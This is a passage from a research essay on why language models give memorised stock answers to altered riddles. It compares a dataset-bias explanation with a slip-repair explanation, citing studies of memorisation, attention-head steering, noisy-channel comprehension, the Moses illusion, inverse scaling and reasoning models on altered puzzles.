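The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new ones, up from almost none. Guessing would solve less than 1 per cent, because there are 256 ways to assign eight people to two roles. Xie and colleagues also used Llama3-8B's internal numbers to predict whether a statement about a puzzle was true. After fine-tuning,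 predictions from the middle layers were almost perfect, and much more accurate than before.

Memorisation and reasoning can rise together because the memorisation score is the share of puzzles a model solves multiplied by the share of those it fails after a change. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20 per cent of its training puzzles and fails 80 per cent of those after a change, for a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Later it solves all of them and fails half after a change, for a score of 0.5. By this measure it has memorised more, but the share of puzzles it solves in both versions has also risen, from 4 to 50 per cent. Llama3-8B showed this pattern during training, as its memorisation score rose while the share of solved puzzles it failed after a change fell.

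It was hard to predict which puzzles a model memorised. Given one puzzle that Llama3-8B solved consistently and one that it did not, a classifier using the puzzles' text picked the consistently solved one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the model's internal numbers raised this to 70 per cent.

These results show that training on a puzzle can make a model memorise the answer without fully understanding the puzzle, but not that memorising the answer makes the altered puzzle harder. In the invented example, accuracy on altered puzzles rises during training, but more slowly than accuracy on the originals. For the dataset-bias account of riddles to be right, a model must do worse on the altered riddle than it would have done if it had never been trained on the original.

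The solutions to knights-and-knaves puzzles vary, as the answers in school arithmetic do, so a model gains more from learning a general method for them than for the feathers riddle. Fine-tuning on riddles might therefore produce more memorisation and less reasoning than Xie and colleagues found.

In one of their tests, which does resemble the feathers riddle, knights lied and knaves told the truth. The fine-tuned models got almost none of these puzzles right, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score for this change was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with good character and disregard the new rule. But knights also told the truth in the puzzles used for fine-tuning, so the association may have come from there. Repeating the fine-tuning with invented names for the two roles would remove the older association and show how much of the error remained.

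### Recall and the prompt inside the network

If a model has memorised the stock answer, something inside it must make that answer more likely than the one the question calls for. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict in questions about facts, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can recall Warsaw from its training or copy London from the prompt.

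A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds new values to the numbers in each list. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

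When the model recalls a fact, its first layers add associated information to the list for "Poland". Later attention heads carry some of it to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "Warsaw". Other heads find the word "London" in the prompt and raise its score. Because each part adds to a running total, researchers can estimate how much a single head contributes to either answer.

Suppose recall adds 3 to the score of "Warsaw" and copying adds 4 to the score of "London". If nothing else matters, London leads by 1 and has a probability of about 73 per cent. If one head supplied 2 of Warsaw's 3 points, a researcher could experiment on the model, rather than only observe its scores, by multiplying that head's output by −0.7. Warsaw's score would fall to −0.4, and London would lead by 4.4, with a probability of about 99 per cent.

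Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran this experiment on Pythia in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired 248 countries and territories with the wrong capitals to make about 63,000 prompts. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the capital in the prompt 26 per cent of the time and the memorised one 43 per cent. When they multiplied the output of one of its 384 attention heads by −0.7, these figures changed to 86 and 4 per cent.

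They also counted how often each country appears in the Pile. Models were more likely to recall the real capital when the country appeared often in this training text, and larger models recalled it more than smaller ones. Reversing the chosen head's output removed the effect of frequency, which links the effect to that head. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) extended the comparison to 31 models and more kinds of fact. Recall again tended to be more common in larger models and for more frequent names, but model families differed a good deal, and the phrasing of the question could change the result substantially.

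The head that Yu and colleagues found mostly promoted geographical words and did not control recall in general. When they applied the same change to a wider set of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model did not follow the prompt more often, and more of its answers matched neither the remembered fact nor the prompt. Strengthening recall was also harder than weakening it, and turning the head up raised how often the model gave the remembered capital only from 43 to 50 per cent.

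*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 10,000 prompts. Each prompt first redefined a fact, for instance by stating that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeated the sentence without its ending. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, followed the redefinition 96 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, the heads that favoured the true answer worked by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its score, rather than by raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers made two of these heads attend five times as strongly to that word, the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent.

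If riddles work the same way, a model could represent the fact that the bricks weigh two pounds and still give the stock answer, because other parts of the network suppress the changed detail. Ortu and colleagues also found that models recalled the true word more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, this happened almost 45 per cent of the time for the most similar pairs, compared with 30 per cent overall.

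The details may not hold for newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on the original models but found that the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. In such a model, recall may depend on many heads that each contribute a little, so changing two of them might do almost nothing.

These prompts also differ from an altered riddle. A prompt about Poland contains the competing answer, so the model only has to copy it, but in the altered feathers riddle the model has to compare two weights to work out the right answer. The memorised answer about Poland, Warsaw, is also correct, so a model that ignores a false statement about Poland may be doing what its users want.

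### A direction between recall and reasoning

A study of reasoning questions comes closer to this problem. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's internal numbers on questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic, with those on questions that need recall, such as the capital of a country. They averaged the numbers for each group at the last token of the question and subtracted one average from the other:

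direction = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions

Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's internal numbers makes what the later layers receive more like the input from a reasoning question, whatever the question, and subtracting it makes that input more like the input from a recall question. The researchers used separate questions to choose the size of the change. On the reasoning part of a large exam-style test, the change raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 29 to 45 per cent, but Mistral-7B's only from 21 to 22 per cent.

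Hong and colleagues also used the direction to look for memorised answers to the GSM8K arithmetic problems. When they pushed four models towards recall, accuracy fell more on the GSM-Symbolic versions, which have new numbers, than on the originals. A slight push improved accuracy a little on the originals. This is what would happen if the models had seen the original problems in training and remembered some of the answers.

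Some of their other evidence is weaker. They collected 184 questions that a model had answered wrongly and that seemed to be on the wrong side of the divide. After they pushed each one to the other side, the model answered 21 per cent correctly. But accuracy can only go up on a set of questions the model got wrong, so a push in a random direction would have been a useful comparison.

More reasoning did not always help, either. Asked how fast a sound wave travels when its frequency is four times as high, one model reasoned that the wave would travel at a quarter of the speed. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered with the remembered rule that the speed stays the same.

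It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two groups of questions differ in subject and style as well as in the method they need, although the same direction worked for physics and mathematics, and for English and Chinese. It might reflect whether a question looks as if it needs reasoning, rather than how the model answers it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two groups, but asks whether it stays the same when a model is trained further.

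Riddles would be a good test. If the stock answer comes from recall, the altered feathers riddle should lie nearer the recall side than the question about two pounds of zinc and one pound of cork, which needs the same comparison. Pushing the model towards reasoning should make it choose the bricks in the altered riddle, but should not change its answer to the original, where the weights are equal. If the model stopped answering "the same" to both versions of the riddle, the push would only have suppressed that phrase.

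Even a clear result from changing a trained model would not show where the stock answer came from. Hong and colleagues measure memorisation by changing the question, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured it by leaving examples out of training. Hong and colleagues do not establish whether the two kinds of memorisation depend on the same parts of a network.

### Training matched models with and without the riddle

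The most direct test of dataset bias would be to train several models that differ only in the riddles they have seen. They would have the same design and starting parameters, and would read the same text in the same order, except for a small number of passages. The experimenter would then ask each model the original, altered and disguised riddles, and record its most likely answer and the probability it gives to the answer "the same".

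Four versions of the training text would separate dataset bias from inability:

| Training text | Dataset bias predicts | Inability predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No copies of the riddle | Altered riddle usually right | Altered riddle often wrong |
| Many copies of the original | Altered riddle often gets the stock answer | Altered riddle still often wrong, now with the stock answer |
| The original and some altered copies with right answers | Fewer errors, even with weights not in the copies | Right mainly on the weights in the copies |
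| The original and extra comparisons of other materials | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

The model that has never seen the riddle matters most because it shows how hard the altered question is with no memorised answer to recall. If that model answers correctly and the model trained on many copies does not, the copies caused the error. If both fail equally often, the copies affect which wrong answer the model gives but not how often it is wrong.

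With newly written riddles, an experimenter would not have to find and remove every copy of a famous one. They could write 200 riddles, each with a stock answer, and randomly choose whether each appears 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in a model's training data. The number of copies of each riddle would vary between models, so any difference in errors would be due to the number of copies rather than the riddle itself. The experimenter could also vary how many copies have a changed detail, to find how rare altered versions must be before a model gives the stock answer despite the change.

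Other researchers have used parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues left documents out of training, and Hernandez and colleagues controlled how often passages were repeated, but they measured prediction and copying, not answers to altered questions. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles they had chosen and tested them on altered versions, but those models had already been trained on an unknown amount of similar text.

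Fine-tuning a model on invented riddles would take much less compute than training one from scratch, and it would be a reasonable first step. But a model trained on 1,000 riddles in a row at the end of training may learn them differently from one trained on riddles scattered among millions of other documents. Mixing the riddles into a longer stretch of ordinary text would be closer to normal training.

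The models would also have to be large enough to compare two weights when the question is disguised. A very small model would fail every version, so its errors could not be attributed to the familiar riddle. The effect might grow with size, because in the experiments on capitals larger models more often recalled facts that contradicted the prompt. Testing this would require training models of several sizes.

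## Whether the model repairs a slip or looks for a trick

Training matched models on data with and without the riddle could show that the riddle's text causes the stock answer, but it wouldn't show what a model does with the changed number. The model may give the number too little weight, or it may treat the number as the asker's mistake and answer the original riddle.

According to the slip-repair account, a chat model treats the changed detail as a typing mistake and corrects it, as users expect it to do with their real mistakes. A poster on the Straight Dope message board proposed this in the thread *The next page in the book of AI evolution is here*, after a model based on GPT-3.5 failed a question about two pounds of feathers, which the poster had also misread. The poster compared the model to an experienced pilot who lowered the landing gear when the captain called for "flaps 1", because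 he was expecting a different call. A useful model has to correct small errors, but the poster thought the correction "went overboard" here because the riddle was familiar.

Some models can correct mistakes. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) tested this by corrupting instructions and asking language models to restore them. This corrected most of the mistakes, particularly when the word error rate was no higher than 30 per cent, but Llama-2-7B-Chat made matters worse and Mistral helped little. These instructions did contain errors, but the slip-repair account also requires a model to treat a correct and sensible question as a mistake.

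### How common slips would have to be

The noisy-channel model of comprehension gives a rule for when a listener should do this. It treats a sentence as a message that may have changed on its way from speaker to listener, through a slip of the tongue, a typing error or a mishearing. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people follow the rule, which is an application of Bayes' theorem:

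P(meant | written) ∝ P(meant) × P(written | meant)

The first factor on the right is how often people mean a given sentence, and the second is how often an attempt to write that sentence produces the one on the page.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chat model about feathers and bricks. In this invented example, 9,950 of them mean the original riddle, and one in 1,000 of those writes "two pounds of bricks" by mistake. The other 50 mean the altered question and write it correctly. About ten people have then written "two" by mistake and 50 on purpose, so the chance that someone who wrote it meant the original is

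(0.995 × 0.001) / (0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

The literal reading is about five times as likely, and a listener who wants to be right should answer that the bricks weigh more. Repair becomes the better bet only if more than about one in 200 askers makes this slip. Other invented numbers give different results:

| Askers who mean the original | Slips among them | Chance that the asker meant the original |
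|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 99.5% | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 | 67% |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The share of people who mean to ask the original riddle therefore matters as much as how often they misstate it. That share may be lower among a chat model's users than in its training text, because people who ask chat models riddles are often testing them. A model that applied the share from its training text to its users would too often treat deliberate changes as slips.

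The example also assumes that everyone who alters the riddle alters it the same way. If the 50 people split evenly among five versions, only ten of them write "two pounds of bricks" on purpose. About as many write it by mistake, so the two readings become about equally likely. But one slip in 1,000 is probably too high for this mistake, because someone who means "a pound" would have to type a different word and add an "s" to "pound". A listener who is still unsure can answer the question as written and mention the other reading.

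### How people and models repair sentences

Lecture slides by Gibson, *Language processing over a noisy channel*, give the main results of the 2013 experiments. Participants read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered a question about each, such as whether the daughter received something. Someone who takes this sentence literally answers no, because the candle received the daughter, while someone who restores a missing "to" before "the daughter" answers yes.

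When one added or missing word could explain an odd sentence, people read it literally 56.1 per cent of the time. When the explanation took two changes, as in "The ball kicked the girl", they read it literally 93.4 per cent of the time. Leaving a word out by accident is easier than adding exactly the wrong one, and people also repaired missing words more readily than extra ones. They read sentences with a missing word literally 46.0 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 per cent for sentences with an extra word.

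The researchers then made errors seem more common by putting mistakes into 30 of the 60 unrelated sentences in the test. People repaired more, and literal readings fell from 56.1 to 42.7 per cent. When the researchers instead raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, people repaired less, and literal readings rose to 72.6 per cent. The formula predicts both changes. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* reports that how people correct grammatical errors, such as "The gift for the children are under the bed", similarly depends on how often speakers make each kind of error.

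In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), Cai, Duan and colleagues gave sentences like the candle-and-daughter one to ChatGPT and Vicuna, an openly available chat model, and ran each item 1,000 times. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT gave the non-literal reading for 92 per cent of the implausible sentences with a missing "to" and 56 per cent of those with an extra "to". Vicuna's rates were 54 and 47 per cent, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

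ChatGPT's result is the best evidence that a chat model does something like slip repair. A crude association between mothers, daughters and candles would produce the same answer whichever word was missing or extra, but ChatGPT's answers varied with the kind of error, as people's do. However, the sentence with the missing "to" may be harder to analyse for other reasons. These sentences also describe something absurd, which is a good reason to suspect a mistake, whereas two pounds of bricks are ordinary.

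Extra work can push some newer models towards repair. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models had to do arithmetic as well as interpret an implausible sentence. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini then shifted towards the plausible reading, and often denied that a sentence had its literal meaning. Other models did not show this pattern. The shift looks more like the effect of a processing limit than a judgement about how likely the writer was to have slipped, since extra arithmetic doesn't change that likelihood.

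### Wording that suggests a trick

A model that repairs a slip discards the changed detail, while one that looks for a trick keeps the detail and tries to explain it. A riddle's wording can encourage the search for a trick. In several of Fascendini and colleagues' pairs, both versions end with "How is that possible?" In one altered riddle with this ending, someone has ten peaches, loses three and is left with seven. People seldom ask how something is possible when it obviously is, so a listener who assumes the question has a point may look for a catch.

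The feathers riddle has no such phrase, but an altered version may have the same effect by being too easy, since few adults need to ask whether two pounds are more than one. The model's answer on Hugging Face's site described the question as meant to trick the listener, which suggests more strongly that the model was looking for a trick than that it was repairing a slip.

The phrase "How is that possible?" is not enough to mislead most people, who seldom looked for a trick in the altered riddles. It is also missing from some pairs, such as those with altered riddles about what to call a fly with wings and what has keys and can open locks. Comparing error rates for pairs with and without the phrase would be an easy first check of its effect, though the two groups differ in other ways.

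A better test would add the phrase to a plain story that resembles no famous riddle, such as "A baker has nine loaves, sells four and has five left. How is that possible?" Models should sometimes invent a trick here if the phrase prompts them to look for one, but they should do the subtraction if they have only memorised particular riddles. A model could also have learned from its training text that the phrase usually comes before a trick, which would be dataset bias too, but tied to the phrase instead of to one riddle.

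### People who miss the wrong word

People make a similar error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002), a doctoral thesis, tabulates two decades of research on this Moses illusion. In the first experiment, by Erickson and Mattson in 1981, participants saw questions on a screen for five seconds each. They missed the error 52.3 per cent of the time, though only four questions contained one. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the rate fell to 26.5 per cent.

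People miss these errors even when they know the facts. In a 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit, participants who had studied the true facts beforehand still missed 31 per cent of the errors, against 35 per cent for the others. Attention matters more than knowledge. In a study by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, people missed 32.9 per cent of the errors when the instructions gave speed and accuracy equal weight and 18.3 per cent when they stressed accuracy. Brédart and Modolo, using French statements, found that people missed the wrong name 9.2 per cent of the time when it was in a prominent position, as in "It was Moses who …", and 34.1 per cent of the time when another part of the sentence was in that position.

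A research summary from Carnegie Mellon University attributes the illusion to the rest of the question, which activates the familiar story so strongly that people don't notice the mismatch. This explanation is closer to dataset bias than to deliberate repair. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that people caught more of the errors when the question was in a hard-to-read font. The same font made them less accurate on undistorted questions, apparently because they relied less on the first answer that came to mind.

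Ignoring the wrong name usually does no harm, because "two" still answers what the asker meant, but ignoring the second pound of bricks makes the answer wrong.

Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of 1942 show that people can also persist with a familiar method even when they have read the problem correctly. In one problem, participants had to measure out 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems with the same solution, participants were given jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method works here, but so does 23 − 3. Most of the practised participants used the long method, while people without the practice usually found the short one. Many practised participants then failed a later problem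 that only the short method solves, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25.

Practising a method was enough to cause the error in Luchins's experiment, without participants needing to suppose that the jar sizes were misprints. A model's use of a familiar solution therefore does not by itself show that the model took the changed detail for a slip and repaired it. The comparison is loose, because the participants had just practised the method, while a chat model given one riddle in a new conversation has only its training to draw on.

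### Moses questions for language models

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers asked a series of models questions of the Moses kind. One question asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, answered as if nothing were wrong 72 per cent of the time. Smaller and older models often gave irrelevant answers instead, because they lacked the knowledge that the illusion depends on. The researchers checked whether each model had the relevant knowledge, and counted an answer as an illusion only if it did.

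*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) describes further tests with newly written questions, such as where whales have their gills, and reports that the biases had disappeared in GPT-4. Yet GPT-4o, a later model, failed most of the famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues had made trivial. Evidently, a model that notices false statements in questions can still miss a change to a riddle, since the altered riddle contains no false statement.

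Models don't share every human illusion either. People often accept certain ill-formed comparisons as good sentences. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) finds that the noisy-channel formula helps predict how acceptable people find each one. It also cites evidence that the probabilities GPT-2 and GPT-3 assign to such sentences show no sign of the illusion.

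### Whether the replies show signs of repair

A model that treats the changed detail as a slip could mention the error in its reply. The reply labelled as GPT-4's did mention an error, but only after giving its verdict, so the remark cannot have caused the verdict, although both may have come from the same earlier computation. The verdict also kept the changed number, comparing a pound of bricks with two pounds of feathers. The transcript that first suggested slip repair is therefore weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems.

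A listener can correct a slip without mentioning it, so silence is only weak evidence that the error went unnoticed. It is stronger evidence when the listener has been told to report errors. Cai and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Vicuna to answer trivia questions but to say "wrong" if they detected an error, and gave them an example. One question called the comic-strip dog Snoopy a cat, and another version called him a mouse. ChatGPT reported 13 per cent of the errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one and 17 per cent when it was less close. Vicuna reported about 2 per cent of either kind. The questions came from a study by Hannon and Daneman, whose human participants responded correctly to 53 to 68 per cent of such questions, according to Büttner's table.

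So ChatGPT either failed to detect most of the errors or detected them and did not follow the instruction. Models may also tend not to challenge a question. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test of instructions that go against training habits, includes a flawed multiple-choice question about a typing error. A model picked one of the options anyway and argued that the ordinary word "then" was the mistake. The researchers concluded that it had the correct answer but did not correct the question. This is only one example, but it shows why a model's failure to point out an error is poor evidence that it missed the error.

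Asking the model to copy the question before answering would show whether it had kept the number. But a model that copied the question correctly and then answered "they weigh the same" might still be repairing a slip, since a reader can know exactly what someone wrote and think they meant something else. The experimenter would also have to ask the model which question the person probably meant.

Telling the model that the wording is intended is a more direct test. If this lowered the slip rate in the invented example from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that the asker meant the original would fall from 17 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the model should almost never repair the wording. Yan and colleagues told models that their puzzles were correct, but this closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the original and altered versions. Slip repair can explain some errors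 on these puzzles, but probably not most of them, unless the models disregarded that assurance. Yan and colleagues also asked the models to read the puzzles literally, which should have discouraged them from looking for tricks, so the result counts against both explanations.

The surgeon riddle provides similar evidence. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that models kept giving this answer when the parent who died was the mother, and even when the text emphasised that the surgeon was male. Typing "mother" for "father" could be a slip, but emphasising the surgeon's sex is unlikely to be one. The paper gives no failure rates for these versions. It compares the error to the Moses illusion, in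 which people associate a question too quickly with a learned answer, and argues that such failures don't prove that a model lacks the ability to reason.

### Rational inference or dataset bias

Slip repair and dataset bias can amount to the same calculation. In the earlier example with scores, "the same" started with a lead of 5.3, which the changed number had to overcome. A slip rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to a shift of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) towards the right answer. The right answer then leads by 1.6, and "the same" has a probability of 17 per cent, as in the noisy-channel formula. You therefore can't tell from the failure rate on a single question which description is correct.

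Fascendini and colleagues reply that the name makes no difference. That is fair as a judgement of performance, but the two explanations have different implications for the error rate. If the model is repairing a slip, the rate should depend on how likely the asker is to have made the mistake, whereas under a simple form of dataset bias it should depend on how closely the text resembles the riddle.

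| Change to the test | Slip repair predicts | Simple dataset bias predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the riddle's other words | More stock answers | Fewer, because the wording is less familiar |
| Typing errors only in an unrelated sentence before the riddle | More stock answers | Little change |
| The weight given twice, as "two pounds (32 ounces)" | Almost no stock answers | Somewhat fewer |

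The first row is the most useful because its predictions are opposite. Typing errors might also make the question harder to read, so the experimenter should add the same errors to a disguised version and compare the two. Giving the weight twice is a strong test of repair because the asker would have to make two matching mistakes. The boat puzzle, in which o1 needed two changed words instead of one, fits both slip repair and a competition between scores.

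A broader version of the dataset-bias explanation could account for all three of repair's predictions. The training text contains many typing errors followed by replies that ignore them, and a model could learn from these when to correct a question. Repair would then be learned from the data, and the model would still strongly favor the original riddle as what the asker meant because that riddle is so frequent. The remaining dispute would be over whether the likelihood of a slip affects the model's answer, and ChatGPT's answers about mothers and candles suggest that it sometimes does.

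Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the source of non-literal readings as controversial. Some researchers think that people misinterpret the sentence, while others think that people understand it correctly but make the error afterwards, when answering the question about it. Researchers could help separate these possibilities in models by replacing a model's internal numbers during a run.

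## What chat training, size, written-out reasoning and prompts change

If a model fails an altered riddle under one prompt but solves it under another, it had the ability to solve it and didn't use it the first time. The same is true if it fails with a setting switched on but succeeds with it off. Chat training and size are less direct tests, because changing either produces a different model. Comparing those models can still show whether the error exists before chat training and whether it becomes less common as models grow.

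### Before and after chat training

One way to test whether chat training causes the error is to compare the probabilities a base model gives to two possible endings of a text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes such a task, the Memo Trap. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

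The Memo Trap has 936 items. One is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Like an altered riddle, it has a plainly stated detail that conflicts with a familiar run of words. The model is right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", the proverb's usual ending. Guessing would be right half the time, and people who checked a sample of the items agreed with every intended answer.

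OpenAI shared results for two versions of GPT-4, one of them an early version with RLHF, and both scored below 50 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues had no further details of either version, but the names suggest that the other had no chat training. If so, it already preferred the familiar ending after pretraining. Most of the other models in the contest were base models, and the larger ones chose the proverb more often, so chat training is not needed for the error, at least on this task.

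Chat training may make a related error worse. Another of the contest's tasks, Resisting Correction, asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often. This trend was stronger in Anthropic's RLHF models, and in versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated replies, than in base models. We would expect this if people who rate replies prefer corrected text, so it gives the slip-repair account some support. However, the researchers did not put the prompts into the dialogue format that Anthropic's chat models expect, which may have affected the result.

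A third task gave the opposite result. The model sees a sequence of alternating As and Bs and has to end it unexpectedly. Among the larger models, only the two versions of GPT-4 and the further-trained GPT-3 models ever got this right. Training on people's preferences can evidently strengthen either the habit of following an instruction or the habit of tidying up the text.

Chat training could also change how often the stock answer appears without changing which answer the model prefers. Suppose a base model gives the stock answer, "the same", a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If chat training multiplies the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by four, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the stock answer appears in about 84 per cent of replies. If the stock answer had started at 0.4, it would drop to about 16 per cent. A rise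 in errors could therefore come from this sharpening alone, so an experimenter should record both probabilities before and after chat training.

ChatGPT had a similar problem with poetry. For a long time it tended to rhyme even when users asked for a poem without rhymes. One user gave davinci-002, an older OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions, a heading for a non-rhyming poem about pizza, and it wrote a clumsy poem that didn't rhyme. Given the same heading, ChatGPT running GPT-4 rhymed throughout. The user argued that a stronger model can't lack an ability that a weaker one has, so chat training must have hidden it. On this view, training on people's ratings makes a model default to safe, familiar verse, much as ChatGPT used to repeat the same few jokes.

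The argument shows how chat training could produce an error that looks like inability, but it isn't evidence about riddles. It is also weaker than it seems, because a weak model may leave out rhymes only because it can't write them. The riddle would be a better test. A base model that gives "the bricks" the higher probability in both orders, and with several pairs of weights, must be using the numbers.

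### Larger models

On the Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest in most of the model families that McKenzie and colleagues tested. In Google's PaLM family, it rose slightly at the largest size but remained below the score of the small PaLM models. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Larger models are usually better at comparing numbers and following instructions, so if inability caused these errors, they should have become less common with size.

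The researchers also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. Small models got better at the Memo Trap as they trained, while large ones got better at first and then worse. Worked examples in the prompt raised these models' scores, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They cite a finding that models memorise roughly 19 per cent more of their training text with each tenfold increase in size.

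This is good evidence that a model can repeat familiar text instead of using a stated detail, even when it is able to use that detail. But the task is flawed because the familiar word could begin a longer ending that obeys the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy", and a larger model might be better at finding such endings.

Altered puzzles don't show such a steady decline. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested chat models from the Qwen2.5 family on 34 altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25 per cent, the 7-billion model 51 per cent, the 14-billion model 49 per cent and the 32-billion model 46 per cent. The margins of error for the three larger models are about seven points, so their scores are not clearly different. A model needs some ability to solve an altered problem,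 but beyond that point a gain in skill may be offset by a stronger memory of the original. The balance can differ between models, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on altered riddles.

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on ordinary questions too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 such problems out of 1,485 from five standard tests. On these, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66 per cent and models with at least 70 billion averaged 42 per cent. But the researchers selected the 115 because small models did better on them, which enlarges the gap. The problems also aren't altered riddles.

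### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

Reasoning models should do better on altered riddles if writing out the steps makes the changed detail harder to ignore. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PHANTOM RECALL* with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. They took most of the originals from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections, and wrote the variants by hand. Each variant changes a number, a rule or another detail so that the answer is different and often trivial. They use "phantom recall" to mean giving a remembered solution, or the reasons for it, when that solution no longer fits.

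In one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and walk along the edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

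This is an explicit case of slip repair, and a reasonable one, because picking one given direction at random makes little sense. The reply to another variant is harder to defend as slip repair. In the familiar puzzle, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In the variant, it is three days, but the reply still recommended the lions, on the grounds that they would be dead or extremely weak. The model used the new number but misstated what three days without food does to lions, which made the old solution fit.

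Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on the unaltered puzzles. On the variants, the best of six commercial models solved about 60 per cent. They arranged these models in three pairs and labelled one of each pair "thinking" and the other "non-thinking". Their scores show that each pair consists of two different models, not one model in two modes:

| "Thinking" model | Solved (%) | "Non-thinking" model | Solved (%) | Only the first solved | Only the second solved |
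|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7 | GPT-4o | 29.5 | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3 | 37 | 25 |

The last two columns count variants. Both o3 and GPT-4o solved 41 variants, and both failed 57. Of the other 51, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved 3, a clear difference. The matched-pair test that Jiang and colleagues used gives z = (48 − 3)/√51 ≈ 6.3. For the Gemini models z is 2.1, and for the Claude models it is 1.5, a value that chance alone would equal or exceed about one time in eight. These z values are all too high, because the 149 variants come from only 25 puzzles and so are not independent.

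The design can't show how much of o3's lead comes from reasoning, because the two models also differ in age and training data. The standard prompt asked every model to reason before answering, so the design doesn't compare writing out steps with not writing them. The reasoning model differs here in that it was trained to reason at length.

Qwen 2.5, one of five smaller, openly available models tested, has 7 billion parameters and solved 74 variants, compared with GPT-4o's 44, although a language model marked Qwen's answers and people marked GPT-4o's. Qwen's wrong answers averaged 51 steps, while those of the other four small models averaged between five and nine. The researchers regard Qwen's long answers as a sign of too much reasoning, yet it had the best score of the five.

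Some of the errors also depend on how answers were marked. In one variant, a man needs exactly four litres of water and already has a jug containing four litres, so the correct answer in the key is zero pours. A reply of one pour was marked wrong, but it was a slip in the final count and shows much less reliance on the famous solution than a long series of pours would.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

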